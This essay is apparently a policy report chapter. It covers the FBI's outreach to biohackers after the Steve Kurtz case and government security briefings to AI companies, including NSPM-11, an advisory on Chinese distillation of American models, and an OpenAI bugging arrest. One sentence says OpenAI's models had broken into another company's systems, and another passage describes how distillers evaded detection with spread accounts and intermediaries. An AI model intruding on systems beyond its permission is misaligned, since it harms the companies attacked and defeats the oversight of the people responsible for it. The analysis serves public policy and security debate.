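In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, woke to find that his wife Hope had died in the night, and he called the emergency services. The couple made art installations about biotechnology and kept a small laboratory at home, with harmless bacteria growing in dishes. The local police found this suspicious and told the FBI. Agents held Kurtz for 22 hours without charge on suspicion of bioterrorism. Dozens more in protective suits searched the house, took away books, computers and manuscripts, and removed Hope Kurtz's body from the coroner for further tests. A week later the state health commissioner concluded that nothing in the house endangered anyone and that she had died of natural causes.

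In July a grand jury refused to bring bioterrorism charges but indicted Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, for mail and wire fraud. The alleged fraud was that Ferrell had helped Kurtz obtain $256 worth of harmless bacteria. The offences carried a maximum sentence of twenty years. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2007 and was fined $500. In April 2008 a federal judge dismissed the indictment against Kurtz, ruling that the alleged acts would not be a crime even if he had committed them.

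Kurtz was never charged with bioterrorism, contrary to some later accounts. Zimmer (2009), in *The Worry of Biohacking*, called the affair Kafkaesque and blamed ignorance of basic biology. Daniel Dvorkin, of the University of Colorado, wrote in The Scientist's *Mail* that scientists would be right to avoid the FBI until it changed the policies behind the case, and that better public relations would not help. Some amateurs drew the opposite lesson. A biohacker (an amateur who experiments with genes) argued in a 2010 talk, preserved on the website diyhpl.us, that anyone with glowing bacteria and a nosy neighbour should explain themselves to the police before a raid.

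Professional biologists had their own grievance, which dated from the autumn of 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to news offices and politicians, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Agents then approached biologists, some of whom were already helping the FBI as anthrax experts, and treated them with what felt like suspicion. Lempinen (2011), in *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach to Biotech Researchers and DIY Biologists*, reports a poll of researchers from the following years. About a third were comfortable sharing details of their work with federal agents, and 14% were comfortable with the FBI monitoring it. 11% thought the bureau should judge whether research had dangerous uses. 6% thought it proper for agents to ask them about a foreign colleague, and even fewer thought it proper to ask about an American one.

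### A biochemist with a badge

Edward You, the agent who ran the programme, had worked on gene therapy and then on cancer drugs before the September 2001 attacks led him to join the FBI. After four years of counter-terrorism work in Los Angeles, he moved to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, which the bureau had created in 2006. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, he said that governments can control nuclear and chemical weapons at the source because they need particular materials and rare expertise. But dangerous microbes occur in nature, scientists publish their methods, and anyone can buy most of the equipment. Nuclear-style controls would also slow research on vaccines and other defences. He concluded that the FBI needed the help of biologists, who were best placed to notice a colleague doing something odd.

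The FBI already had agents to take biologists' calls. Each of its 56 field offices has at least one weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator, an agent whose work includes getting to know local universities, companies and laboratories. The coordinator also leads the investigation if there is an incident. The network was uneven at first. In 2009, auditors from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that field offices had not consistently identified the most serious threats in their regions. The bureau had also not set specific qualifications for coordinators, according to Fox News' *Watchdog Finds Shortcomings With FBI's WMD Tracking Unit*.

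Edward You's role was to get biologists to listen and then introduce them to the local coordinator. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror* (2026), he calls himself "a glorified matchmaker". The introductions began in August 2009 at a San Francisco conference on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with designed DNA. The FBI organised it with two federal departments and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One guest, the scientist Jean Peccoud, remembered being "mostly scared" by the invitation, according to Upworthy Science's *Meet the Scientists on the Frontlines of Protecting Humanity*. The purpose turned out to be to get scientists and the FBI talking before they needed to. Years later Colorado State University, where Peccoud teaches, gave FBI staff a hands-on course in synthetic biology, according to the university's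 *FBI gets synthetic biology crash course at CSU*.

In November 2009 the FBI co-sponsored the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams build modified organisms, and ran a booth and a workshop there, according to *The FBI and biohackers* (Wolinsky, 2016). Ellen Jorgensen, who was about to help found Genspace, a community laboratory in New York, met Edward You at the event. She had heard about Kurtz and was wary, but decided that an amateur laboratory in New York after 2001 should approach the FBI first. The Boston coordinator introduced her to his New York counterpart. When Genspace opened in Brooklyn in December 2010, a senior agent from the New York office came to the party.

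AAAS introduced the FBI to professional scientists. Lempinen reports that they had held more than half a dozen joint meetings by the spring of 2011, and that agents and researchers worked through invented incidents together at some of them. Edward You used the society as a "sounding board" to check that scientists would understand the bureau's message and find it relevant. Claudia Mickelson, a safety official at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the meetings had "removed a lot of the worry". The AAAS release has no second poll to compare with the first, so her impression is the only evidence that professionals changed their minds.

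### What the FBI asked for and what it offered

The FBI wanted biologists to call when something looked wrong. Edward You gave the Combating Terrorism Center examples: a colleague becoming radicalised, strange questions about someone's research, and suspicious orders of materials. He called the people who would report such things "a network of sentinels". In an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he compared their tips to emergency calls about reckless drivers. He also wanted biologists to tell him where the science was heading, because officials could not predict it.

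The outreach gave amateur biologists an FBI contact who already knew what their laboratories were for. According to a transcript, *Security issues session* on diyhpl.us, the San Francisco coordinator, Sean Donahue, gave an example in June 2012. If a community laboratory reported a burglary, the local police might panic at what they found inside, as they had in Buffalo, but he could telephone them and vouch for the owners. He said that he was not a regulator and would not arrive unannounced. In New York, the bureau also helped Genspace deal with the fire and health authorities. The outreach helped the bureau too. Donahue said that members of Congress and others were angry about unregulated amateurs, and that the FBI could now tell these critics it was talking to the amateurs.

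Donahue was speaking at the programme's most ambitious event, a three-day workshop in Walnut Creek, near San Francisco. At the time, scientists were disputing whether to publish experiments that helped bird flu spread between mammals, and some newspapers were asking whether amateurs would copy them. Biohackers came from Europe, Asia and the United States, and the FBI paid for most of them to travel. Three German journalists who had spent two years experimenting at home found more than 30 other guests there (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013, *Becoming biohackers*). MadLab, a community workshop in Manchester that also sent someone, put the number at about 60 (News Sniffer, *Manchester's MadLab spends time with the FBI*).

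In one session an agent described a fictional biohacker named Deb, who sneaked castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, into a shared laboratory and picked aggressive political arguments with other members. The agent asked the audience whether they would report her. The FBI's answer was yes, and the next slide showed Deb working secretly at home, shortly before her arrest. Nathaniel Head, the supervising agent, said no when asked whether anyone had ever come across a real Deb. The example was also awkward because it included political argument among the warning signs.

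Donahue's own advice was more restrained. When one organiser asked whether laboratories should call whenever someone suspicious walked in, he said they should call when their own members could not settle a worry, or when someone was working with the pathogens and toxins that federal law restricts. The bureau would then run basic checks, such as for a criminal record.

### What came of it

Nobody measured what the outreach achieved. At the workshop, Mackenzie Cowell, co-founder of the amateur network DIYbio, asked Head for metrics that foreign guests could use to interest their own police. Head replied that police like to know what is going on in their area, and gave no figures, according to *Joseph Jackson*, a transcript of another session, on diyhpl.us. The organisers handed out evaluation forms asking what participants found valuable, according to a transcript of the opening remarks on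 diyhpl.us, but the FBI doesn't seem to have published the answers.

The available figures measure how much outreach the FBI did rather than what it achieved. By June 2012 the bureau had held three conferences with amateur biologists and visited about 20 universities. DNA 2.0, a company that makes genes to order, was in daily or weekly contact with law enforcement. Edward You of the FBI told the Combating Terrorism Center that scientists reported potential crimes "very" rapidly, but he gave no count of reports, cases or convictions.

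The notes of a 2011 meeting on diyhpl.us (2011) include one case. Someone had been working in an apartment with lentiviruses, which geneticists use to carry genes into cells. The FBI looked into it, and the prosecutor declined to bring charges. The evidence is thin, because the notes cover the case in two short sentences, though they credit the story to You. They also mention that Genspace had rejected a number of applicants. The community laboratories had produced "no identified threats", You told the Combating Terrorism Center.

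There would probably have been no attack from a community laboratory even if the FBI had never contacted one. According to Akst, in *Don't Fear DIYbio*, a 2013 report from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, concluded that amateurs were unlikely to pose a serious threat. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* explains that amateurs struggled with even rudimentary experiments, and that the members who did sophisticated work were mostly trained biologists. The main suspect in the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an army scientist with a top-secret clearance, and meetings with hobbyists would not have uncovered him. One participant at Walnut Creek asked why the bureau gave so much attention to a few hundred amateurs when tens of thousands of people were earning doctorates in biology. Head answered that it was visiting universities as well (it also had a board of university presidents),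 but had met "a huge wall" of academics who thought that agents would only distract them from their grants.

The best evidence that the outreach helped is a tip about opioids. Members of the synthetic biology community told You that researchers were learning to modify baker's yeast to turn sugar into opioids. A drug gang, or an addict with a home-brewing kit, might one day be able to make the drugs without poppies. You told the story on a 2015 panel, in Worth's *Policy Makers Shakers and Breakers*, and again after he retired, when he credited a group of students. Because the tip didn't involve a germ or a terrorist, the bureau's usual methods would probably have missed it. But You is the only source for the story, and he does not say what the FBI did with the information.

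He also gives the programme too much credit on ethics. In the 2026 interview he describes foreign guests going home from the international workshop, introducing themselves to their astonished national police, and helping to write American and international codes of conduct. The police visits may well have happened, but the codes came before the workshop. A speaker at the 2012 workshop said amateurs had drafted them at meetings in London and the United States the year before. The FBI encouraged the codes, but DIYbio and the Wilson Center ran the project, with money from a private foundation.

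The relationships depended on a few people and on travel funding. In September 2014 Nathan McCorkle, who had attended in 2012, read in *The Economist* that the FBI held an annual conference for amateurs, and asked on a mailing list whether the FBI had stopped inviting him (*diybio article in the economist*). In April 2017 a charity, Open Philanthropy, gave Genspace $15,000 so that leading amateurs could travel to meet the FBI and maintain ties under a new administration. The bureau was still giving biosecurity workshops in December 2019, with a different agent speaking, according to ASU Now's *ASU hosts biosecurity conference on synthetic viruses, DIY biology, disaster preparedness* (2019). Ed You left for another department at about that time and never returned to the programme. He now runs a consultancy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Ed You Bio*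 (2026). Meanwhile the movement has grown. *DIY biology a risk in the making* counts 64 community laboratories and more than 30 other groups, and argues that the skills gap between amateurs and professionals is closing.

### The people who stayed away

European biohackers were much less willing than Americans to work with the FBI. Many remembered the Kurtz case, and Wolinsky reports that Cathal Garvey, an Irish biohacker, turned the FBI down. Rüdiger Trojok, one of Germany's most active amateurs, told Charisius and colleagues that the request to report suspicious members reminded him of the methods of the Stasi, the East German secret police. "Biohacking is not the FBI's, it's a civilian business," Trojok said. Europeans also had less to gain, since an American agent could not vouch for them to their local police. German amateurs interviewed for *Make your own laboratory* (2025) had little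 or no contact with their own regulators, though they thought that more would help.

Critics suspected that the outreach was a polite form of surveillance. An FBI spokeswoman told the German journalists that the bureau was not watching or investigating any amateur laboratory and that none had ever had to close. They reported her statement but called it "the official line, anyway". No evidence has emerged that agents used a friendly visit against their hosts, but nobody outside the FBI could check. The programme did let the bureau learn who was doing what, and where, without a warrant, and its agents said openly that this was its purpose.

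The charge of co-option is easier to support. No university or company would pay to bring biohackers together from a dozen countries, so the FBI did, and became one of the movement's main patrons. It also chose the programme and argued for reporting suspicious members. Cowell, who was friendly to the FBI, complained at Walnut Creek that an outside authority was bringing the community together when it ought to be organising itself. Between sessions, some guests discussed how to work around the bureau. Still, the American laboratories had sought the contact knowing what it involved. Jorgensen said that they had been "dragged kicking and screaming" into more organisation than they wanted, but that this was a small sacrifice for being able to do science.

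Neither supporters nor critics ever saw the arrangement under strain. Megan Palmer, a Stanford researcher who worked with the programme, told Motherboard's *Why Is The FBI Reaching Out To Student Bioengineers?* that it had not yet faced a "triggering event", meaning either a disease outbreak for which people suspected biologists or a discovery by biologists that the FBI had been monitoring them too closely. Either could have destroyed the trust between them. KQED's *If You're Scared About DIY Bio Labs Read This Story* (2016) reported that a 2016 workshop on community laboratories judged their self-regulation to be working, but thought an "unfortunate incident" was becoming more likely as the laboratories multiplied.

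### Would it work for AI?

The local contact should transfer most easily. Several of the leading AI companies are covered by the same San Francisco field office that dealt with the Californian amateurs. The agent would need to understand how people build and attack AI models, as You understood gene therapy. There is some evidence that software people will listen to such an agent. You says that when he gave talks at DEF CON, a large hackers' convention, about foreign governments collecting Americans' genetic data, the audience asked how they could help. But he and the audience had a common enemy, and he wasn't asking them to report their friends.

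In both biology and AI, companies can also screen for misuse. Most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA, and members of one industry consortium make about 80% of it, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*. These companies compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Student teams from the University of Lethbridge in Canada have tested this screening for them. In 2013 a team disguised toxin genes, and both participating companies caught them. In 2017 another team used a different disguise, and none of five companies caught it. The students shared their results with the consortium and worked with it on improvements. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is in a similar position because it receives every request, and it can hire outsiders to look for gaps.

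DNA screening is still a modest safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* argues that it covers only a narrow part of the route from a digital design to a living organism, and that Congress is only now considering even limited measures. For AI, the comparison with a DNA supplier fails once a developer publishes its model weights, because anyone who downloads the model can copy it without limit and run it in private, leaving no later orders to screen. AI users also have no one working beside them. A neighbourhood watch works in a shared laboratory because members see what the others bring in, and BioCurious, a community laboratory in California, has a safety committee that reviews work with unfamiliar organisms. The other members would have had nothing to report if the imaginary Deb had used a laptop.

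Tacit knowledge has made it hard to turn a recipe into a working biological weapon, though scientists dispute how much of a barrier it remains. In AI, it mostly protects developers, because few people know how to train a frontier model. Using a finished model takes little skill, and a rival can avoid much of the training by distilling or stealing one, so AI developers' know-how protects the public less than biologists' know-how has.

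The amateurs also wanted the FBI's support because their laboratories were small, poor and faintly disreputable, and a good word from the FBI could reassure a landlord or a fire inspector. OpenAI and Google have lawyers and lobbyists for that. They may want secret intelligence about who is attacking them, which agencies share less readily than praise. AI researchers will probably react more like the professors who saw the FBI as a distraction than like the amateurs. A counterintelligence officer is also likely to ask about foreign colleagues, which only 6% of the researchers in the poll thought proper.

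Finally, the FBI had years to build relationships with amateur biologists, and as far as anyone knows, nothing went wrong. Agents who introduce themselves at AI companies are starting after an incident, since OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems by July 2026.

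## Warnings from agencies to AI companies about espionage and theft

Edward You wanted biologists to tell the FBI what they had seen, but in cases of foreign spying, the FBI often has information that the possible victim lacks. It can share this information in a threat briefing, a meeting or notice in which it tells a possible target who may attack it and how. American AI companies have received such briefings since at least 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to offer them more.

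### From an intercepted message to a changed password

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign hacker tells a colleague that their group has the password of an engineer at an AI company. The company could lock the account in minutes if it knew. But the message is secret, mainly because anyone who read it would learn whose communications the NSA can intercept. If the hackers found out, they would change how they communicate and the agency would lose its source.

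Officials therefore prepare a second version for the company. Intelligence reports often have a "tear line", below which the writer puts a summary for people with a lower clearance or none. In this case the summary might mention only that foreign hackers are interested in engineers at AI companies. An official passes it on, perhaps through an FBI agent who already knows the company's head of security. If an employee has a security clearance, the official can show that person more in a room approved for classified information. The company then searches its records and changes passwords. Ideally it also tells the agency what it found, so that analysts learn whether they interpreted the message correctly.

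Any of these steps can fail. A start-up may have no cleared staff. In a larger company, the cleared executive may not be allowed to repeat the details to the engineers who would have to act on them. The summary may be too vague to use, because the most helpful details often expose the source. If the agency shares the address of the server the hackers are working from, for example, they will notice when the company blocks it. Approval takes time, and someone with a working password can copy a lot of files in an afternoon. The company may never reply, since its lawyers may not want to describe its weaknesses to an investigator, and the agency then can't tell whether its warning was useful, late or wrong.

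The NSA has described one case in which it did more than pass on a summary. According to The Washington Times (2024), Jami Wise, deputy chief of the agency's China Strategy Center, told a 2024 conference that the NSA knew hackers were targeting a particular capability that a company offered. The company worked with the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which shares information with industry. The agency bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine and worked with four industry partners to try to contain the threat. Buying the device may also have helped keep intelligence secret, since officials can discuss a flaw in a commercial product without mentioning an intercepted message. The newspaper's report does not give the outcome.

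### The first briefings

In the summer of 2023, FBI officials told reporters that foreign states were increasingly trying to obtain American AI research from companies, universities and government laboratories. Some of the methods were legal, such as investing in American firms. The officials considered skilled people among rivals' top targets and thought foreign states used lucrative offers to recruit them, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*. Anne Neuberger, a senior White House official, told the same outlet that the government had given leading AI firms defensive briefings, particularly as they stopped publishing their models.

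The public part of this warning was very general. An official on the FBI's call with reporters declined to rank the threats and said the bureau had not yet brought any AI-related case to court, according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*. In March 2024, prosecutors brought such a case, charging Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms.

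By September 2024 the NSA wanted closer relationships with a few large AI developers. Its collaboration centre had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years, but its new head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times that for AI she wanted "quality over quantity". The agency planned to tell the developers it chose what it knew about state hackers who were targeting or misusing AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity at scale. Walter would not name the developers.

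Walter also addressed two reasons a company might refuse to work with the NSA. She said that doing so did not draw extra attacks, because hostile states were targeting these companies anyway. She was adamant that the centre's work with companies played no part in America's own hacking operations. The first answer is plausible, but a company has no way to check the second, because the NSA conducts such operations and keeps most of its work secret, including what it learns about a partner's systems.

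AI companies needed help with security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) rates their defences on a five-level scale. Level 2 is enough against opportunistic criminals, level 3 against well-organised groups without government backing, and only level 5 should stop a determined leading state. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most AI laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. He thought that reaching level 5 might take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget, which would put the company behind rivals that spent less on security. This was his main argument for a partnership with the government, which has the expertise and does not compete with the companies.

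### What the White House offered in June 2026

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, but in section 4(c) he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The aim was to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. As listed in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the partnerships may include:

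- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone";
- better physical and computer security at data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The offer includes much more than briefings. Engineers can act on a red-team exercise's findings about their own network without learning any secrets, which avoids the problem of the vague summary. However, the company must let government hackers study that network in detail. Public help with data centres makes sense because few companies can plan for sabotage or a spy among the builders as well as the Pentagon can. The benefit of support like that given to defence contractors is less certain. Ladish recalls that China stole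 many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure companies and using that access to reach others. AI developers also depend on long chains of suppliers.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* emphasises that the offer is voluntary, and the memorandum's use of the word "may" lets each agency decide how much of it to provide. Trump also made the memorandum subject to available funds, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

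Section 3(b) of the memorandum could also affect which companies get help. In it, Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off or alter an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and threat-intelligence sharing is one of the permitted grounds. A developer in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon might therefore keep receiving warnings under a contract only if an agency head signed a waiver and reported it to the White House. This makes little sense for security, since theft from a company in disfavour does just as much damage.

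Trump also made the odd choice not to assign the partnerships to CISA, whose job includes advising industry, or mention the FBI, which investigates spying inside the United States. The FBI can still take part as a member of the intelligence community. Agencies have to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a company's security chief may hear from several of them about the same threat.

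### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October. Neither the White House nor the NSA seems to have published a list of partners or announced that the partnerships were in place. On 1 October, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still urging closer work between government and industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). On 5 October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in the White House's new AI task force.

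The NSA had been talking to developers over the summer, but mainly about testing new models, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, named no companies. In August he did not indicate whether the testing arrangement was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). In October the agency's Super Intelligence Security Center joined CAISSI, CISA and others in publishing advice on how organisations should prepare for and manage AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

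That advice is public, so it isn't evidence of a partnership. Some partnerships may be secret. Foreign intelligence services could use a public list to learn which companies have help and which don't, and Walter had refused to name partners two years earlier. But the secrecy also prevents the policy's critics in Congress, or a smaller developer deciding whether to apply, from seeing whether the agencies did what Trump ordered.

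### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued the most detailed public warning so far. They accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that distillers can use a rival model's outputs both when first training their own model to predict text and when later refining how it responds. American developers generally forbid customers from using their models this way to build competitors. But they can't simply refuse all suspicious questions, because a distiller's questions can look like any other customer's.

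According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that the six companies had used billions of tokens (fragments of text) in millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had persuaded many investors that a frontier model could be cheap. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

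The agencies described in some detail how the companies avoided detection by spreading their requests over many accounts and using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

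According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the agencies asked American developers to watch for unusual accounts and usage volumes, and to share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers of model access. The agencies also asked developers to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

The last request is the most troubling. It asks the developer to alter the answers without telling the suspect, though the developer should inform legitimate researchers. As The Next Web points out, an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. That customer might be a hospital or an engineer checking a design. The developer could instead limit how fast a suspicious account can ask questions, or close it. A distiller would notice and open another account, but an innocent customer would also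 notice and could complain.

### The replies, and how strong the evidence is

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In the fuller statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique everyone uses and that American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models. It also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private companies.

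The charge of double standards is partly fair. CyberScoop noted that the American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own training material. But Chinese developers commonly publish their weights and let others build on them, whereas the American companies had forbidden the use the agencies describe. If the agencies are right about the false accounts and hidden origins, the distillers also knew they lacked permission. The ministry's last objection is harder to dismiss. Companies normally enforce their terms of use through their own lawyers, and the agencies justified their involvement by treating the companies' technical lead as a national interest.

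Most of the detailed evidence comes from the developers, who have an interest in the outcome. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral* reports that the company linked a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one actor controlled them all.

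Some outside evidence concerns Kimi K3, a large model that Moonshot released on 16 July. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build it. A screenshot in which the model introduced itself as Claude was already circulating. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, then analysed its answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this, but a developer might also collect such answers by accident from the public internet.

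*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the government had offered no evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Those innovations don't contradict the accusation, because a company can both invent things and copy. The evidence as a whole makes large-scale distillation likely. It is much weaker for the agencies' larger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, because nobody outside these companies knows how well their models would perform without it.

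### Whether the warnings help

The largest American developers could already have known most of what the advisory contained. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their accusations in February. In April, Kratsios wrote in a memo that the government had information about "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China, and the White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The same month, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, The Insider reports. The agencies recommended such exchanges in September, about five months later.

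The advisory may have been more useful to cloud providers, resellers and smaller developers, which can't see the whole pattern from their own records. An official warning also gives a company's security staff something to show a manager who thinks they are exaggerating. Only governments are likely to have good information about how much Beijing knows, although the agencies didn't explain their judgement of this.

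Public accusation does not seem to have deterred anyone immediately. If OpenAI's attribution is correct, people associated with Moonshot were trying to extract protected reasoning from OpenAI's models only days after Kratsios accused Moonshot by name.

There is even less public evidence about secret warnings. Neither the FBI nor the NSA seems to have published how many it has given AI companies, how long they took to arrive, or whether any led a recipient to stop a theft. Google Cloud reported that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracks, though it did see attempts at distillation. The lack of observed direct attacks might mean that the defences work, that the groups weren't trying, or that nobody noticed their attacks. Ladish thinks most attacks by states go undetected, and in 2024 he expected that some had already taken model weights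 or other important secrets.

Agencies have reason to keep their successes secret, since publishing one can reveal how they obtained the information. They could still publish aggregate figures, such as the number of warnings, the typical delay and the share that companies found useful, without revealing their methods or naming anyone. The best-documented American case is still the NSA's device, and nobody has said how it ended.

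### The recorder in the conference room

Distillation is done remotely, but a spy inside a company can overhear its plans. On 30 September 2026, a team that OpenAI employs to look for surveillance equipment found a recording device on the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. The company traced it to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

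Prosecutors say Alfozan, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025, plugged in the device two days before the sweep. Executives used the room for confidential discussions, and he was not authorised to be there. FBI agents found a second, identical device in a bag he had left at the office, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. He had also allegedly asked AI chatbots about the company's meeting rooms and its leaders' calendars.

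The Saudi engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint doesn't allege spying. Prosecutors wrote that he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. They say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers told the court that he was working towards American citizenship and was not a flight risk, but on 19 October a judge ordered him held without bail. He had not yet said how he would plead.

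Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was less cautious than the prosecutors. In a statement on the arrest, he spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". There is a precedent, since a jury in 2022 convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. But if Alfozan was acting for himself, Clayton presented an elaborate but ordinary case of corporate spying as an attack by a state.

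As far as the public record shows, no agency had warned OpenAI about him. The company found the listening device in a routine search and then went to the FBI. The two cooperated well from that point, with OpenAI gradually reducing his access and coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. This is some evidence that it helps to know an agent before trouble starts, which is the principle behind the FBI's visits to biologists, but any large company that found such a device would probably have called the FBI.

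### Former spies and fake applicants

AI companies are also hiring from the agencies that issue these warnings. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on its board. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, monitoring threats among its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises these moves from a Financial Times investigation.

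Former intelligence officials who work at AI companies know which questions to ask when a vague notice arrives, and their former colleagues will take their calls. Those who keep their clearances may also see fuller versions, which partly solves the problem of having no cleared staff. But an engineer who objects to military work may reasonably wonder how much a colleague from the CIA still tells old friends there. In 2024 Walter said that her team at the NSA had not dealt with Nakasone in his role as a board member, which suggests that she understood how such contact would look.

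Some intruders try to get into AI companies by applying for jobs. Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing in November, that it had been targeted by people "seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure staff after they joined.

Fake applicants are easier to detect than pressure on genuine employees. A company can meet every candidate in person, check their documents and call former employers, but a check at hiring cannot detect a threat made two years later to a parent abroad.

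### What vetting costs foreign-born staff

The help with vetting in section 4(c) could be as limited as an agency teaching a company how to run its own checks. It could also include comparing a list of applicants with intelligence records and advising against some of them. Trump did not specify in the memorandum which he intended.

The stronger version could catch someone whose links to a foreign intelligence service appear only in secret files, but it would also affect people who would struggle to defend themselves. Officials who look for foreign relatives, travel and contacts will find more of them among immigrants than among people born in the United States, whatever either group has done. An official who advises against an applicant may not be allowed to explain why. People refused a government security clearance can usually appeal, but an engineer who never hears back from an AI company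 doesn't know there is anything to appeal. American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, but a secret recommendation would make such discrimination hard to prove.

Alfozan's case shows how little screening at hiring might achieve. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A thorough investigation in 2025 might have found contacts in Saudi Arabia, but most immigrants have contacts in their home country. A rule that excluded him for such contacts would also have excluded many honest engineers.

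The FBI said in 2023 that foreign states were trying to recruit American AI talent with generous offers. Those offers become more attractive to researchers who feel that their employer suspects them, which would help America's rivals. Failed prosecutions of Chinese-born academics have already made some scientists feel this way.

Measures that apply to everyone avoid most of these problems. OpenAI's sweep for devices did not depend on anyone's nationality. The company has also separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory, according to Constantin. Companies could also brief staff on how foreign intelligence services approach people and whom to tell if it happens. Employees under pressure from abroad are more likely to ask their company for help if it has not treated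 them as suspects.

Vetting also produces files that are worth stealing. Applicants for American security clearances have to list their debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which is roughly what a blackmailer would want to know. Ladish points out that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records and many fingerprints from the government's personnel office. An AI company that gathered similar details about its researchers would have to protect those details from the same people who want its model weights.

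## Reports from AI companies to government about misuse and dangerous capabilities

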